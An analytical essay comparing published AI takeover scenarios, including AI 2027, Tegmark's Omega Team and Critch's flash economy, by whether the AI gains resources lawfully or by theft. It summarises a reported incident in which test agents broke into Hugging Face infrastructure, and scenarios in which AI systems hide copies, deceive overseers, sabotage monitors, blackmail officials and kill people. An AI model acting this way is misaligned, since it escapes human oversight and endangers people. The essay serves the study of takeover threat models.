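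The incident is better evidence about copies of an AI system than about competing systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents did not belong to rival owners, and they had no customers, savings or lawful income to weigh against what they might gain by breaking in. The test asked them to hack something, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. None of this shows whether the same agents would steal if they were running a profitable business.

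Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives one investigator's personal view of where such behaviour could lead. To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which would begin inside an AI company. She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running on their developer's computers. Such a group could recruit each new model and weaken the company's monitoring as people handed more of its work to AI. The company would pay for the computers throughout, so the agents could get much closer to a takeover without stealing money or selling anything.

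## Stories that mix the features

Cotra imagines a takeover with one group of agents, a hidden plan, and no stolen money. Few of the well-known stories mix features in this way, so it is hard to tell which feature makes Clippy steal or the Production Web trade. Five other scenarios separate some of these features, making it easier to see which ones affect the economic route.

### A fast takeover by many dealmakers

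Critch's flash economy, version 1d of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, unfolds almost as fast as Clippy's story, but through trade. A fictional company, CoinMart, gives away bargaining software to get people using its new currency, GasCoin. Businesses that run on this software, called DAOs, search the web for companies that could profit from dealing with one another, introduce them by email, and take a cut through a smart contract.

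Most DAOs work out within a week that better bargaining would earn them more. Like Clippy, they need computing power for experiments, but they get it by making deals with companies. They can do this because they have had an income from the start and nobody is trying to delete them.

By day 90, many DAOs can predict how institutions, including the stock market, will behave, and can work out companies' private information. One DAO that has done well in the stock market buys control of many large property companies. It hires about 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's total, to build free solar-powered houses with the help of robots. They build 10,000 houses a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the year, when robots have replaced many of the carpenters. Other DAOs subsidise the project because it improves their reputation, and some religious leaders call it a miracle. Governments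 respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem to be doing good.

Much of this would be legal. Publishing true information on an anonymous news site is often lawful, and giving a private citizen a yacht isn't usually bribery. Critch doesn't say how the DAOs do their detective work, and some of it might break the law. He also doesn't say who owns the DAOs. To control a property company, a DAO would need a legally recognised person to hold the shares. If the developers held them, the DAO would be on the lawful route, but if it invented a shareholder, it would be using a false name, as Sable's freelancers do.

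The clearest crime, the drone visits to heads of state, comes only at the start of the second year. By then, the DAOs have begun building mines and well-defended factories, and trade has put them in a position to make threats. Three of them then start covering the planet with factories that build other factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. One factory would become nearly 280,000 in a week if none ran out of materials.

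Critch takes no position on how fast such a story could happen. He agrees that a single AI could build factories like these, but thinks competing systems might be more likely to, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

### One AI and the people who own it

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, opens with a story in which the owners of a single, far superior AI use it to take over the world. In *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt published in Nautilus, a secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, switches on an AI called Prometheus at nine o'clock one Friday morning. The team has made Prometheus especially good at programming AI systems, and by nightfall it has improved itself enough to start earning money.

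The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet because they don't know what goals it might develop. Prometheus writes small programs, which the Omegas run on computers rented from Amazon. The programs do small paid tasks, such as transcribing recordings, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Each dollar spent on computing earns more than two dollars, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the Omegas can double their money three times a day. They soon earn $1 million a day, and more would attract attention.

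They consider the stock market next, but new rules on derivatives limit what they could do there, and they expect to make more by selling their own products. Computer games look best, since they estimate that a single game could turn $1 million into $250 million in a week. A security specialist on the team objects that a game needs full access to the player's computer, which Prometheus might use to escape. They choose animated films instead. Their streaming site charges 49 cents an episode, earns $10 million a day within a month, and passes $100 million a day after three months.

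The film money pays for data centres and research. Companies that the Omegas secretly control sell better batteries, solar panels and medicines, then spend much of the profit on community projects that employ people who have lost their jobs. The Omegas also set up free news channels, using them first to gain people's trust and then to try to change their politics. Eventually an international charity funded by their companies does most of what governments used to do.

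Almost all the money comes from selling people things they want at low prices, yet the Omegas lie from the first day. By then they have spent months opening thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts under fictitious names. They invent film studios in places such as Yakutsk, which they expect few journalists to visit, and hire spokespeople to repeat the story. Later, Prometheus advises them on whom to bribe, and planned coups or uprisings remove the last dictators who can't be bought.

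This complicates the idea that a deployed AI will keep to the lawful route. Prometheus has an owner and a purpose-built computer cluster, and the company's chief executive picked the team. The Omegas use false names because they think governments would do almost anything to shut them down or steal their code. So even an AI with every legal advantage can take an illicit route if its owners have something to hide.

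The planners are also human, and at the end of the excerpt they are still in charge. According to Impett's *New Left Review* review, *Prometheus Wired*, Tegmark insists Prometheus would be bound to slip out of their control. It would then inherit something close to a world government without having had to take over any of it alone. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the AI systems have the goals their developers intended, and a chief executive uses them to effectively become dictator of the world. The team's guesses for the chance of this, assuming AI itself doesn't take over, range from 2% to 20%. They think the chance is higher if small groups count too, and the Omegas are a small group.

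### A slow takeoff with one winner

Many writers expect a slow takeoff to produce several powers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give two reasons. A company that develops advanced AI commercially would probably license copies to others, and its competitors would have time to catch up.

Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that one project might win even in a soft takeoff. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists his view as having no sudden jump but a single dominant project at the end. Clarke and Martin's summary of the scenario describes one AI system pulling ahead of the others, whereas Kokotajlo's post is mostly about whether any company or government could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

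He starts by assuming that AI will change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Since that revolution, he argues, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If history speeds up by a factor of 10 to 100, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and technology companies sometimes have leads that long. A project can build its lead by using everyone else's published ideas while keeping its own secret, so it doesn't need to out-invent the rest of the world combined.

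In Kokotajlo's sketch, the leading AI companies stop publishing, and each gets huge investments or becomes part of a government. The leader starts a year ahead, and its lead shrinks to six months. He says those six months would equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own assumption that progress would be 10 to 100 times faster gives 5 to 50 years. His argument works only if six months equals at least 30 years, which requires progress at least 60 times faster, in the upper part of his range.

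The leader can fund all of this lawfully. He expects it to live on investors' money for about five years, much as DeepMind then relied on its parent company while losing something like a billion dollars a year. In the comments he suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on a secret AI project. Christiano objected that a project that didn't trade would fall behind those that did, because it would need other companies' equipment and private inventions. Another commenter thought the leader could sell AI services without revealing how they worked, as Google does with its search engine.

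Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is 100 ideas ahead and the rest of the world produces 100 ideas a year, which gives the leader a one-year lead. If the rest of the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, a 100-idea lead lasts only about five weeks. A project that gets most of its ideas from the public supply can't add secret ideas fast enough to make up for this. One reader asked whether the number of ideas might matter more for conquest than the length of the lead, and Kokotajlo answered that it might.

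In the same correction, he explained that he had imagined AI systems taking over a company, which would then take over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, not war. He later helped write a detailed story much like this.

### Asking permission

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, and in the one called the race ending, AI kills almost everyone. The story begins at OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain sells AI products while it races to build better ones. In 2026 it earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing.

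In early 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a system called Agent-2 might be able to escape, hack into other computers, copy itself and avoid detection. That is Clippy's plan, but none of OpenBrain's systems tries it. By September the company has a much more capable system, Agent-4, which has goals of its own and is willing to deceive people to achieve them. It doesn't try to escape either. It already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and as long as it seems trustworthy, people will keep giving it responsibility, including the job of designing its successor.

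Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it anyway, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to gather power and remove threats on its behalf. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules. It might blackmail a stubborn official, but only when extremely sure that nobody will catch it.

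Earlier, Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare Agent-4 to a chief executive who puts up with regulations and dreams of the day someone will cut the red tape. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, do this by creating special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive the usual rules. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The robot economy could double in about a year by itself, but it grows faster because it can trade with the human economy.

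In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems propose a peace deal that will replace them both with a single new system, Consensus-1. People think it will serve both countries, but it serves the two AI systems. When the zones fill up in 2030, Consensus-1 asks for land that people are using. It gets permission easily, because trillions of dollars are at stake and it has captured governments and the media. After about three months of building around people, it finds them too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

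The race ending has everything people associate with a fast takeover except theft. Ability jumps within months, the AI has a vast lead and a secret plan, and one system remains at the end. The route is lawful only in how the AI gets its resources, because governments and investors willingly provide its factories. Agent-4 deceives its overseers every day, and Agent-5 sabotages the systems that monitor it, which might get a human employee prosecuted.

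### People who don't stop it

The AI systems in the race ending are far cleverer than the people they deceive. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, describes a takeover by systems only slightly better than people at the skills that matter, although "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. A competent civilisation would catch and contain such systems, but the writer doubts that ours would.

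In the main example, such systems work with human sympathisers to develop a deadly virus. The research is slow, and some of it appears in public blog posts. Worried people have no power to stop it, and the people who do are busy, unconvinced or involved. The writer cites real mistakes at AI companies as evidence of carelessness. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a training reward, which taught a model to write text that was as sexually explicit as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. At Meta, the director of alignment had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. People noticed both mistakes and could correct them, so these incidents are weak evidence that a society would ignore a virus under development.

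The scenario is more useful for thinking about money. The writer thinks an AI is more likely to find many volunteers than to need to trick people into helping, because people will find it exciting, agree with its goals or expect to profit. Those volunteers could legally own its servers and sign its contracts, so even an escaped AI could run a business without a false name. Karnofsky's AI systems also use human allies as owners, but have to keep the arrangement secret.

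The writer also expects people to ignore early warnings, including AI systems acquiring resources on their own. If nobody punishes theft, an AI has little to lose by stealing, and a rich AI no longer has reason to behave better than a poor one.

One commenter doubted that such weak systems could kill everyone and suggested that they might wreck the AI industry first. In the commenter's example, bots are good at scams and hacking but bad at writing secure code. The internet fills up with fraud and programs that steal computing power. People go back to paper, factories mostly stop making chips, and the theft breaks down the economy that the bots run on.

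### Sixteen scenarios compared

The table compares these five scenarios with the earlier ones. The last column gives the AI's main route up to the point where people can no longer stop it, because crimes it commits after that point do little to explain how it got there.

| Scenario | Start | Lead | Who plans a takeover | Dominant powers | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's protein plan (2008) | Internet access | Vast | The AI | One | Not explained |
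| Bostrom's four phases (2014) | Either | Vast | The AI | One | Either |
| Ascended economy (2016) | Authorised | Grows slowly | Nobody | Many | Lawful |
| Omega Team (2017) | Authorised | Vast | Its owners | One | Mixed: real products, false names |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1 (2019) | Authorised | Grows slowly | Nobody | Many | Lawful, then theft |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2 (2019) | Authorised | Grows slowly | Perhaps each AI separately | Many | Mostly lawful until a crisis |
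| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff (2019) | Authorised | Months or years ahead of rivals | Left open | One | Lawful |
| Production Web, 1a to 1c (2021) | Authorised | Grows over years | Nobody | Many | Lawful |
| Flash economy, 1d (2021) | Authorised | Large within months | Nobody, at least at first | Dozens, then three | Mostly lawful, then threats |
| Clippy (2022) | Escaped | Small at the first theft, then vast | The AI | One | Illicit |
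| Karnofsky, few AIs deployed (2022) | Escaped | Human level | The AIs | One group | Illicit, then trade |
| Karnofsky, many AIs deployed (2022) | Authorised | Human level, in huge numbers | The AIs | One group | Mixed: paid work, then secret property |
| Sable (2025) | Deployed, with one hidden copy | Large | The AI | One | Mostly illicit |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | Authorised | Grows slowly | Nobody | Many | Lawful |
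| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Authorised | Vast | The AI | Two, then one | Lawful |
| Low-competence scenarios (2026) | Either | Slight | Some AIs and people | Several | Mixed: open help, unpunished theft |

Five of the sixteen stories have a mixed or unspecified economic route. Of the other eleven, eight have mainly lawful routes and three have mainly illicit ones. Some features predict the route better than others.

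In all eleven stories, authorised systems take the lawful route and escaped ones take the illicit route, provided that Sable counts as escaped because its hidden copy organises the thefts. The number of dominant powers predicts the route in nine of them, with many powers meaning the lawful route and one meaning the illicit route. The exceptions are Kokotajlo's soft takeoff and *AI 2027*, which each end with one winner that gets its resources lawfully.

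Planning gives the right answer for eight of ten stories, excluding Kokotajlo's scenario, where the question is open. It gives the wrong answer for part 2 of *What Failure Looks Like* and for the race ending, where systems with hidden aims behave well. Speed is the least accurate of these four features, with the right answer for seven of eleven stories, or eight if Sable's three years count as fast.

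It is hard to find a rule that links an AI's lead in capability to whether it steals. Clippy commits its first theft while running as slowly as it would on a laptop, and Karnofsky's escaped systems are only as capable as people. The superintelligent systems in the race ending ask for permission. In these stories, AI systems tend to steal when they are weak and short of computers.

The AI's start gets a perfect score partly by definition. A lawful route requires a legally recognised owner, and an escaped AI has none, so its route could never count as lawful however honestly it worked. The pattern is weaker if we ask only whether the AI takes things or pays for them. Karnofsky's escaped AI makes money by trading once it has a few servers, and Sable's copies do paid work. But an AI outside its makers' control needs computers before it can earn anything, and in all three illicit stories it gets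 them by crime.

The scenarios are also far from independent. Kokotajlo worked on two of them, and Critch, Christiano and Karnofsky each wrote two. Scott Alexander wrote *Ascended Economy?* and rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style. Critch cites *Ascended Economy?* as an earlier example of his own kind of thinking. Eleven stories by a few people who read one another are evidence of what those people find plausible, but they can't be used to estimate the odds for a real AI.

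### When an authorised start isn't enough

An authorised start does not always lead to a lawful route. The Omegas have every permission they need inside their company, but they break the rules to keep outsiders from finding out what they are doing. In part 1 of *What Failure Looks Like*, deployed systems turn to extortion and theft once these raise profits more than service does. In a real case, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had an owner, computers and an assigned task, although the task was to hack something.

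The low-competence scenarios are an exception in the other direction, since an escaped AI with willing human owners could trade openly. Another exception appears in the comments on that post, where one reader says a modified version of *AI 2027* had Agent-4 escape and work with the governments of states weaker than the United States and China. A government's protection would be more useful to an AI than a company's backing, because the government could make the AI's actions legal, at least within its own country.

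In these cases, the route seems to depend on whether the AI, or whoever is directing it, can get what it wants openly. Consensus-1 can, so it asks. The Omegas can't, because they have to keep Prometheus secret. The Hugging Face agents wanted information about their test's scorer that nobody had offered them. An authorised start may predict the route well because it usually makes it easier, though not always possible, to get things openly.

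### What the writers were trying to do

The route may also depend on what a writer wanted to show. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* names several well-known scenarios, including Branwen's story and *AI 2027*, and suggests that many of them look like attempts to persuade a reader who doubts that AI could defeat competent people. Such stories need a very capable AI because they assume that people will defend themselves reasonably well.

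This would explain why these stories contain so much theft. A story in which nobody gives the AI anything is the safest reply to a reader who thinks nobody would be foolish enough to give it money, factories or weapons. The AI then has to gain power through theft, trickery or invention.

A writer describing a structural danger has to answer readers who say that the police should catch the bad AI, or that its makers should build a better one. The strongest answer is a story with no villain. Critch introduces his stories as ones in which no single source of human or automated agency causes extinction. AIs that stole would weaken his point, so the trade in the Production Web is honest partly because of what he chose to illustrate.

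The writers' own statements support some of this. Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable a slower and more varied path partly to make the story plausible to readers. Tegmark offers the Omega story for discussion, asking afterward whether anything remotely like it could happen and whether readers would want it to. Christiano, by contrast, says in *What failure looks like* that the stereotyped story of a malicious AI surprising its makers is probably wrong, and that he wants to "paint a more realistic picture".

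Kokotajlo and his colleagues also aim at "predictive accuracy". They wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, without trying to reach a particular ending, then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They call the task impossible, describe the story as one of many possible futures, and say that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, which includes the whole period in which the AI gets its factories.

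In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues leave out an AI that can talk anyone into anything, because they aren't sure it is possible and know that such claims make people sceptical. They show Agent-5 lobbying, and say the story would still work if it were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. The need to convince readers therefore affected even this forecast. Still, Christiano and the *AI 2027* team, the writers who say most plainly that they are trying to be realistic, both describe deployed systems that gain most of their power with people's consent. This is modest evidence that the lawful route is more likely, though these writers might share the same mistakes.

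A writer's purpose often determines what the AI starts with, so purpose doesn't fully replace the AI's starting position as an explanation. A writer who wants to show that even careful people could lose begins with an AI that has nothing and so has to steal. Cases where writers changed the starting position but kept the same purpose help separate the two explanations.

Karnofsky describes two branches in a single essay, written to show that AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat everyone. The date and the ability of each AI are the same in both branches. Only the order of crime and trade differs, depending on how each branch starts.

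Critch's stories are a useful comparison because they vary in speed but share the same purpose and authorised start. Versions 1a to 1c take years and version 1d takes months, but in all four, machines get rich mainly by making deals. Version 1d adds covert news sites and armed drones, so speed may have some effect. Critch may also have needed quicker ways to deal with governments that had less time to fall behind.

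### Does the date explain it?

A simpler possibility is that older writers imagined theft because nobody had yet deployed AI widely. Someone writing in 2008 had to explain how an AI could get out of a laboratory, but by 2025 companies were paying to bring AI into their businesses.

The dates in the table don't fit this well. The lawful scenarios run from 2016 to 2025, and several predate the wide use of AI chatbots. The three illicit ones date from 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares published Sable's story in the same year as *AI 2027*, when many people and companies were using AI systems, but Sable still steals in their story. Its maker also releases it to corporate customers, so Yudkowsky and Soares knew about deployment and made it only part of Sable's route.

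The details do seem to depend on when each story was written. In Tegmark's 2017 story, the Omegas have to invent film studios as a cover, because news that an AI was making popular films would cause a sensation. In the race ending of AI 2027, published in 2025, officials and business leaders know that Agent-5 is an AI and talk to it for hours a day.

If people keep accepting work they know an AI did, future AI systems will have less need for false names and could earn more of their money openly and legally. This would help the Omegas, who could sell their films without the studios in Yakutsk. It would help Sable much less, because even a client happy to hire an AI might ask who was getting the money.
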